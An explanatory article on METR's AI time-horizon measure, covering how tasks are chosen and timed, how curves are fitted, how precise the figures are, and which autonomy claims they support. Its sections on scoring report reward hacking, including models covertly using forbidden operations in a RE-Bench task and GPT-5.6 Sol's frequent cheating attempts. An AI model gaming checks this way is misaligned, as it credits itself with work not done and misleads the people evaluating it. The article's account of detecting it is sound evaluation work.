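# Judging claims of AI agent autonomy from time-horizon measurements

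## What autonomy claims assert and what a time horizon is

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of rising time horizons has since become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, and people often cite it when they claim that AI can now work by itself for hours or days. Such claims differ considerably in meaning, and a time horizon is much better evidence for some than for others.

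### Agents, benchmarks and human time

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) that has tools and runs in a loop, so it can act over many steps. A coding agent, for example, opens a file, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. The software that supplies the tools and manages the loop is called the scaffold. A model may do better in one scaffold than in another, so METR picks a suitable scaffold for each model before measuring.

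Researchers usually test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share that the system completes. David Rein, a METR researcher who helped develop the time horizon, described the drawback in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The tasks in one benchmark tend to be about equally hard. Models score near the bottom at first, then improve until they reach saturation, where the leading models succeed so often that the benchmark no longer separates them. Comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 therefore requires comparing different benchmarks by eye. METR wanted a single scale for the whole period and chose human time, which is how long a skilled person takes, or by an expert's estimate would take, to complete a task.

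Rein gives examples of tasks of different lengths. Looking at some file names and picking the one likely to contain a password takes a few seconds. Writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table of data takes a few minutes, though a junior analyst might need half an hour. Near the top of the original range, machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to repair, reasonably well, a neural network whose embeddings (the numbers by which it represents words) someone has scrambled in an unknown way.

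Time is an odd measure of difficulty, and Filan questioned Rein about it. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for someone who knows how, so human time rates the two as about equally difficult, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. Models could already answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can, yet they failed at tasks not much harder than booking a flight, so a scale based on rare knowledge would miss what they lacked. Time might more closely track the number of actions a task requires, though Rein did not want to overstate this. One of METR's own long tasks, an attack on a modified hashing algorithm, depends more on expertise than on a long chain of actions.

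The length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR's testers are skilled professionals with no background knowledge of the project. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. An employee who already knows the code might finish much sooner.

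Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

### From seconds to 27 hours

METR has each agent attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long a task takes a human. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The headline values so far are listed below.

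| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | between 0.5 and 3 seconds |
| March 2025 | best model at the time | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours |

GPT-2, at the bottom of this range, was hardly an agent, since it had no tools and could only continue a text. Rein said one way to test such a model is to compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

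*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest value, measured on a new and harder set of tasks. METR needed a new set because, as it warned in May 2026, it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours with the old one.

Kinniment and colleagues also put the doubling time, the calendar time in which the longest horizon among leading models doubles, at about 3.6 months. Some people still cite a figure of seven months, which describes 2019 to early 2025, before growth sped up. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original study, wrote for METR (2026) in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. The table shows a slightly slower pace. Its horizons rise from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months, which is a little under five doublings, or one every 4.2 months.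 The two rates are unlikely to match exactly because METR fits a trend through many models and the last value in the table is based on different tasks from the others.

Forecasters use these figures to estimate when AI will automate whole kinds of work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast progress, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph*. Risk assessors use the figures too. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) presented its evaluation of GPT-5 as a step towards judging whether a model poses a risk of catastrophic loss of control. In June 2026 METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way before its release, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat.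 Policymakers see the chart through the International AI Safety Report, for which it is a key reference according to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. On social media, according to Transformer, engineers and businesspeople share the chart and suggest, sometimes outright, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### Five claims that sound alike

The claim that an AI agent has a ten-hour time horizon is much weaker than the claim that it can replace a worker. Several distinct claims fall between these two in strength. Here they are, each using ten hours as the number.

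| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run length: the agent ran for ten hours | A developer starts a coding agent in the evening and finds it still active in the morning | A log of the start, the end, any pauses and any messages from people |
| Task length: the agent completed a ten-hour task | An agent builds a working program that would take a skilled programmer ten hours | A check of the result, a sound figure for the human time, and the number of failed attempts |
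| Success rate: the agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time | A company announces a 50% horizon of ten hours | Many tasks chosen in advance, several attempts at each, and a count of every failure |
| Deployed autonomy: the agent does this in real use without intervention | A team hands over ordinary ten-hour jobs and accepts the results without having stepped in | Records of all the jobs handed over, the corrections, the rejected results and the agent's permissions |
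| Replacement: the agent can take the worker's place | A company gives agents everything its programmers used to do | A comparison across the whole job, over months, with the cost of mistakes included |

An intervention here means a correction, hint or redirection from a person while the agent is working.

METR's figures are direct evidence only for the success-rate claim, and only for tasks like METR's. A single finished task shows less than a rate does, because it may be the one success in twenty attempts. A 50% success rate can average very different odds on individual tasks. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

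The largest disagreements concern real use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how agents perform on the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-style horizons from another index of AI capability instead of taking them directly from METR, and some critics objected to that choice. A gap this large would still be hard to explain by the choice of index alone. Automatic scoring probably contributes, because a program usually scores the test tasks and a result can pass its checks without being good enough to use. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that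 had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

The AI Futures Project has clearly defined what replacement would mean. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best without AI. They expect this in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. No time horizon could establish that this point had arrived, and METR does not claim that one could. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks suit a newcomer with little context, come mostly from software-related fields, and have clear goals that a program can check, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and are not scored this way.

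Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raised the same puzzle when horizons were about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them. Slow adoption could explain some of this, but Epoch AI put more weight on the systems' limited abilities. The puzzle remains now that horizons are longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November 2026, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

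Long time horizons in software may be an early sign of what future AI systems will do in other jobs, but they don't show that a present system can do those jobs. Rein granted that a focus on software may overstate what AI can do elsewhere, since developers put so much effort into that field. But if the training methods that work in software are general, extending them to other kinds of work may be fairly easy and mostly a matter of commercial interest.

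### Ten hours of work is not ten hours of running

The most common error is to take a ten-hour time horizon to mean that the agent can run unattended for ten hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review found that people had often misinterpreted the original chart, and attributed this to the complexity of its measures. The name probably added to the confusion, since "time horizon" sounds like a limit on how long something can run.

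METR explains in the first of its frequently asked questions that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, regardless of how long the AI spends on it. METR says it does not mean the length of time that agents can act autonomously. Kwa makes the same correction at the top of a list of the measure's limitations.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and they have less to look up. Many also produce code faster than a person can. An agent five times as fast as a skilled person would need only two hours for a task that takes the person ten. If a company claimed "ten hours of autonomous work" on the basis of that task, the agent would actually have worked for two. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the agent's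 setup and the company hosting the model.

It is also a mistake to infer a long time horizon from a long run. An agent that has been active for ten hours may have spent them waiting for a slow program or repeating a command that fails every time. It may also have done many useful but easy tasks. If it spent the ten hours sorting customer messages that would each take a person a minute, it never attempted a task longer than one minute.

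## How a time horizon is measured

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) first described the procedure behind every figure in METR's chart. The researchers could reasonably have made different choices at most steps, and some of those choices would have produced noticeably different figures.

### Choosing the tasks

The first version of the task suite had 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, whose problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, rated at eight hours each. The other 66, called SWAA (software atomic actions), are single steps of a programmer's work that take at most 30 seconds.

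| Human time | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names | SWAA |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | HCAST |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | HCAST |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | HCAST |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips | HCAST |
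| 8 hours | Build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation | RE-Bench |

The SWAA tasks let the trend reach back to 2019. GPT-3 failed every HCAST task, so a chart based only on longer tasks could hardly have started before 2023. To avoid favouring or penalising the models, the task writers finished a draft set of 71 tasks before running any model on them. They then dropped five that more than one person had failed. The SWAA tasks do little to separate current agents, since GPT-4 already got 98% of them right.

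Many benchmark designers pick problems because current models fail them. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it makes models look worse compared with people than they would on ordinary work. HCAST's designers mostly aimed for realistic tasks instead.

A program scores every task. In a side experiment on issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues had the programmers who maintain the code grade the results instead, which took an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt. At that pace, a thousand attempts would take about 58 hours. Automatic scoring saves this time, but it rules out work whose quality a program cannot judge.

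METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and cannot be trivially split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task.

Without the rule, someone could count a thousand one-hour problems as a single thousand-hour task. Suppose an agent solves 99% of such problems. If it must get every answer right, its chance of passing is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If 950 right answers are enough, it will pass practically every time and appear to have a horizon of at least a thousand hours. Neither result describes the agent's ability, which is the same in both cases, because the result depends on how many right answers are required.

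In the side experiment, one issue turned out to contain two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it. A maintainer needed 235 minutes for one job and five minutes for the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on all five attempts at the long job and full marks on all five at the short one. If they had kept the issue as a single four-hour task, the model would have failed every attempt. Large software projects are harder to classify because a team can divide them up, but only after someone has worked out how the parts fit together.

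### Timing people

METR pays skilled people, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks in the same computer environment that the agents use. It records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

RE-Bench instead gave its baseliners a fixed eight hours to do as well as they could, and the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours became the pass mark for agents. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a special web app, because the usual setup adds several seconds or more to each timing, which is too large an error for a two-second task.

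When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times by multiplying the times together and taking the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of people. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits data in which one person may take several times as long as another, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted agents' success better than the ordinary average did.

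METR leaves failed attempts out of this calculation, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that people often failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI model. Some lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded contractors for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to tasks where they expected to earn more. But the people who succeed at a hard task are probably the faster ones, so counting only their times makes the task look shorter than it is, which lowers the agents' horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

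The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* favours comparing agents with the success rates that people actually achieve instead of a fixed 50%. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so under a fixed rate an agent may have to meet a higher standard than the human baseliners did. Kwa and colleagues computed a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half for the baseliners, although they could be paid for up to eight hours per task. By that standard, GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, had overtaken skilled professionals by August 2025. But the low human figure probably reflects the pay scheme more than ability, which is a good reason not to use it as the standard.

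A cheaper method is to ask experts how long a task would take. METR did this for 21 HCAST tasks in the original study, mainly where no baseliner had succeeded. There is some evidence on how estimates compare with measurements from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues whose annotators had estimated how long each fix would take. METR's baseliners tried four issues from the "under 15 minutes" group and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The difference may be because the annotators had in mind an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which the baseliners had not done. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models to estimate the human times for a different benchmark. Its horizons double about every five months, fairly close to METR's original seven. This gives some support to the trend, but the absolute length of these horizons depends on how accurately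 the language models estimate human times.

The choice of whom to time matters at least as much. On METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One issue required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished in five minutes and a contractor took 93. Judged by maintainers' times, the task would have counted as easy, but the agents never completed it in 30 attempts. Across the handful of issues tested, contractors' times matched the agents' success rates better than maintainers' times did, which supports METR's choice to time people new to the project.

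### Running the agents

METR starts each evaluation with a small development set of tasks that it keeps separate from the test tasks. It uses the development set to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. In the scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used for most models, the model repeatedly writes one command, which the scaffold runs before returning the output. OpenAI's o1 struggled with tools in this setup, so they gave it a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. In Triframe, the model proposes six commands and rates each twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating.

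Using one scaffold for every model would make the comparison simpler but less fair. METR could tune each setup for much longer, as a company with money at stake might. In the original study, o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got two to three weeks of an engineer's time, and the other models got very little. Kwa and colleagues therefore consider their results a reasonable lower bound. Developing scaffolds on separate tasks reduces the risk that engineers tune them to the test.

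The setup seems to have only a modest effect, at least between reasonable options. In January 2026 METR moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect on the original tasks, and 116 and 119 minutes on the enlarged suite.

Agents do not behave identically each time, so METR runs each one on every task several times, eight in the original study and six in its current procedure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that an agent's runs on the same task all ended the same way for 83% of the combinations of agent and task. If runs were independent, with chances set by task length alone, this would happen for about 60%. A seventh run of the same task therefore usually adds little to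 what the first six showed, and a new task provides more information.

METR counts each run as a success or a failure. When the scoring program gives partial credit, a run succeeds only if its score reaches a threshold that represents human performance. Kwa and colleagues also tried using the partial scores directly, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours, about twice its usual figure. Partial scores provide more information on the eight-hour research problems, where few agents reached the threshold. But averaging a score of 0.5 is usually easier than reaching human-level performance half the time, so the researchers thought this method overstated the horizons of recent models.

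Before accepting the scores, METR looks for reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the task as intended. In the RE-Bench task that forbids division and exponentiation, for example, models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways that no automatic check could catch. Staff, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. Counting such a run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the agent might also have been able to do the task as intended. The choice can matter a great deal, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers also check whether agents ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because a low limit can make a capable agent fail.

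### Fitting the curve

Many tasks are similar to each other. In one HCAST family, for example, every task is to construct a crossword, only in a different size, and an agent that can make one can probably make several. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single-task family. If every task had the same weight, it would count 16 times as much, and one skill could dominate the result. Weighting all families equally would waste much of the information from the 16 tasks. The square root is a compromise, and Kwa and colleagues found that the overall trend did not depend much on it.

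The curve itself is a logistic regression, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a measured quantity. It works with the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. The model assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line each time the task length doubles:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

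Here *a* reflects the agent's general ability, and *b* reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both by finding the values that make the agent's observed successes and failures most likely. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so log₂(human time) equals *a*/*b*, and the 50% horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*).

GPT-5 makes a convenient example. METR's original figures for it, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported them, were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Two points are enough to recover the whole line:

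1. In base-2 logarithms, 137 minutes is 7.098 and 25 minutes is 4.644. The difference is 2.454, so the 50% horizon is almost two and a half doublings longer than the 80% horizon.
2. Over that distance the log-odds fall from 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4) to 0. Dividing 1.386 by 2.454 gives *b* = 0.565.
3. Since *a*/*b* must equal 7.098, *a* is 0.565 × 7.098, or 4.01.
4. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, or 8.907 in base-2 logarithms. Its log-odds are 4.01 − 0.565 × 8.907 = −1.02.
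5. Log-odds of −1.02 are odds of 0.36 to 1, and 0.36 divided by 1.36 gives a 26% chance of success.

Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57, so its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The fitted line predicts 66% success on one-hour tasks, 26% on eight-hour tasks and 11% on 30-hour tasks. METR did not get the 26% by counting successes on eight-hour tasks, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

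METR fits a separate slope *b* for each agent, which makes sense if some agents' success rates fall faster than others' as tasks get longer. The drawback is that a few odd results can change the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this change can only improve the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so occasional failures there make the fitted slope shallower and push the 50% point toward longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply and reach 50% sooner.

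One remedy is to give all agents the same slope. METR compared different curves by fitting each with one task family left out and then predicting the results on that family. The common slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a common slope works better than separate slopes, but they questioned whether the line should be straight. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises at all between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the common-slope line on all 12 measures they tried. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within this flat range, so it is probably the less reliable of the two points in the worked example.

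A more radical alternative would drop human times and infer each task's difficulty from which agents solve it, as test designers do with exam questions. This would avoid the errors in the human times, but it would produce an abstract ability score that can change when the analysis includes more agents. METR instead calculates each agent's horizon separately and expresses it in hours.

### How the suite has changed

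The tasks have changed more than the method. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or agents could cheat too easily. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new version gave somewhat different horizons, including 214 minutes for GPT-5, so figures from different versions should not be mixed.

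METR had no strict rule for which tasks to admit, and it acknowledges that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity. The human times for the longer tasks also depend much more on expert judgement. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts set the times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, compared with 29% of all tasks.

According to estimates that Newsroom America describes, some of the harder tasks of November 2026 would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. Others are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues used both baselining and estimation to rate the tasks' difficulty. Baselining every task would be very expensive. Four full attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, so the 2,529 hours behind the original study would cover fewer than 16 such tasks.

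Estimates are much cheaper, but their errors carry over into the measured horizon. If experts estimate that a 20-hour task takes 40 hours, an agent that completes it gets credit for a task twice as long. Nguyen and Fithian add that even perfect times would not be enough, because difficulty may not keep rising with length as it did on the shorter tasks. It could level off again, as it does between two and 30 minutes, and a small gain in ability would then raise horizons sharply.

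## How precise the figures are

A typical METR time horizon could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, even though people quote them to the minute. METR can estimate how fast horizons grow much more precisely than it can estimate any single horizon, because many errors affect old and new models alike.

### Reading the error bars

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, which it calculates by bootstrapping. A program builds an imitation test suite by drawing task families at random from the real one, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. Each draw allows repeats, so some tasks are left out. METR fits the curve to the imitation suite, records the horizon and repeats the process many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results, so it measures how much the figure depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

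In version 1.1 of the suite, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480, so the result is better reported as two to eight hours than as three and a half hours. The published horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa admitted having no idea whether the true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

Comparisons between models are a little more reliable than the intervals suggest. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes in version 1.1, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes that overlaps heavily with GPT-5's. But both models attempted the same tasks, so if the suite contains unusually easy ones, both horizons come out too long, and the ratio between them changes less than either figure does. Small differences still mean little, and Kwa sees no point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

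METR calculates the interval as if the human times were exact and the logistic curve were correct. Errors in either add uncertainty that the interval doesn't include, and they matter more as agents approach the limits of the suite.

### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. No task in version 1.1 was longer than 30 hours, and by early 2026 the best agents were completing many of the longest ones.

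METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is imprecise because the model had too few clear failures to show where its ability ended. The first estimate, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, according to the personal log *AGI Progress Journal*. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She reported that of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

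The mistake was small. METR's code penalised steep slopes, a common statistical precaution called regularization, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, it reaches 50% at about ten hours. If they fall by 0.5, it reaches 50% at almost 14 hours. Plenty of tasks around the ten-hour mark would show which slope is right. With few such tasks, the estimate depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. METR found that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

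The shortage of long tasks also explains why METR distrusted any figure above 16 hours on version 1.1. Kinniment and colleagues later measured 27 hours using harder tasks, but on version 1.1 that figure would have shown little more than that the time horizon was too long for the suite to measure.

### Errors in the human times

Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1 have measured human times, one fewer than in the original suite. Alexander Barry, a statistician who wrote METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, compared the times of people who had completed the same task and estimated that about 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length. For tasks with both an expert's estimate and measured times, about 80% of the estimates came within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at 16 hours could therefore take four.

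These errors do not simply cancel out. Suppose 20 tasks all take eight hours, but experts' estimates range from two to 32 hours. The tasks marked 32 hours are no harder for an agent than the rest, yet an agent that completes them gets credit for 32-hour work. The longest tasks on any list of rough estimates are likely to include many overestimates, which raise the horizons of the strongest agents most.

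Barry estimated the size of this effect with SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which adds random error to the human times and refits the curve, using 200 altered datasets at each level of error. The horizon of Opus 4.6 tended to grow as the error grew. Extrapolating back to human times with no error gives a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours. The extrapolation is uncertain, and Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

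A cruder check was to count every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. This lowered recent horizon estimates by only 10 to 15%, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths cannot be the main reason the figures are high.

Barry's results for Opus 4.6 show how much the choice of analysis matters for one model:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
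| Other reasonable curves | as low as about 8 hours |
| Correction for random error in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All the alternatives are lower than the published figure of 12 hours, which suggests that it is too high, although the published interval extends mostly upward. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its times, and ErnestScribbler estimates that including them would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. That would raise an eight-hour horizon to roughly ten to 12 hours. Nobody has made all these corrections together, so 12 hours may still be about right, but mainly because the corrections offset each other.

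Random errors in the human times matter less than an error that shifts all of them in the same direction. When ErnestScribbler allowed for the uncertainty in each human time, the horizons' confidence intervals became only 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, turning the latest figure of 27 hours into 62 or 12. Such an error is easy to imagine, because there is no single correct choice of person to time. Kwa notes that top engineers at AI companies would be faster than METR's baseliners. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would also make the human times about 25% longer.

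### Why the growth rate is more certain

A doubling time depends on the ratio between horizons, so an error that multiplies them all by the same number doesn't change it. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the longest horizon rose from about one hour to 27 hours. If every human time were twice its true value, the true rise would be from about half an hour to 13.5 hours, which is still 27-fold.

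An error that affects only long tasks does change the doubling time. Suppose the one-hour figure is right but the 27-hour figure should be 13.5 hours. The number of doublings in those 20 months then falls from 4.75 to 3.75, and the doubling time rises from 4.2 months to 5.3. Halving the later figure therefore changes the doubling time by only about a quarter. The effect is smaller over a longer period, because METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. Kwa gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon could be half a second or three seconds without much effect on the long-run trend.

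Growth estimates for short periods are more vulnerable to errors in task times. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that the times for most long tasks are estimated rather than measured. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

The move from the original suite to version 1.1 was an accidental test of all this. METR measured a number of models on both:

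| Model | Original suite, minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

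Most of the new values fall inside the old intervals, though the value for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is just outside. The additional long tasks also made estimates at the top of the range more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

But the changes followed a pattern. Estimates fell for old models and rose for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new interval, 107 to 161 days, extends only about a fifth either side of the estimate, far tighter than a factor of two. Still, changing the tasks had moved the doubling time by a fifth. The new value lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR was not entirely reassured, because that interval describes how much the result might vary with a completely new set of tasks, and the two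 suites had many tasks in common.

Two outside reanalyses support the growth rate. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a different statistical model to version 1.1 and got a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), practically the same as METR's 131 days. Moss warned that the interval was too narrow because the analysis treated the human times as exact.

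ErnestScribbler's robustness check of November 2026 partly filled that gap. It allowed for the small number of people who attempted each task, the failed attempts, and the tasks for which METR had only an estimated human time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This largely settles the worry that the fast growth might be an artefact of imprecise human times.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether the more skilled baseliners had worked on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. If they had, the hard tasks would look shorter than if the same people had done every task. Correcting for this would raise the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones, so growth would be faster than METR reports. Overestimating the length of long tasks would have the opposite effect, so any remaining error in the growth rate could go in either direction.

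A stable doubling time also doesn't prove that growth is exponential. Moss found that a curve with a constant doubling time fitted the data about as well as curves that speed up and one that levels off. The curves differ mainly in their forecasts.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian found that equal distances on METR's chart can represent very different gains in ability. They used METR's 228 tasks and its results for 26 AI models, but assumed a less rigid relationship than METR does between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans.

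Their fuller analysis belongs to item-response theory, the branch of statistics that exam designers use to work out the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. It has two parts:

log-odds of success = agent's ability − *β* × task's difficulty

task's difficulty = *f*(human time) + a deviation for its family + a deviation of its own

The slope *β* is the same for all agents. The function *f* converts human time into the typical difficulty of a task of that length. METR's standard method in effect assumes that *f* is a straight line when human time is on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve that could level off or steepen but never fall. The two deviations allow for some ten-minute tasks being much harder than others. The analysis also accounts for how often repeated runs of the same task end the same way, and gives the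 repeats less weight.

The curve is close to straight except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An agent whose horizon rises from four minutes to 15 has therefore improved very little, because its chances of success hardly change on tasks of any length.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the method by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Most of the improvement over the straight line came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. The new horizons for some of these models fell outside METR's 95% interval, but the old and new curves were almost identical for the strongest agents. The flat stretch is therefore mainly a reason to distrust the middle of the chart, and it hardly affects a claim that a current agent has a horizon of ten hours.

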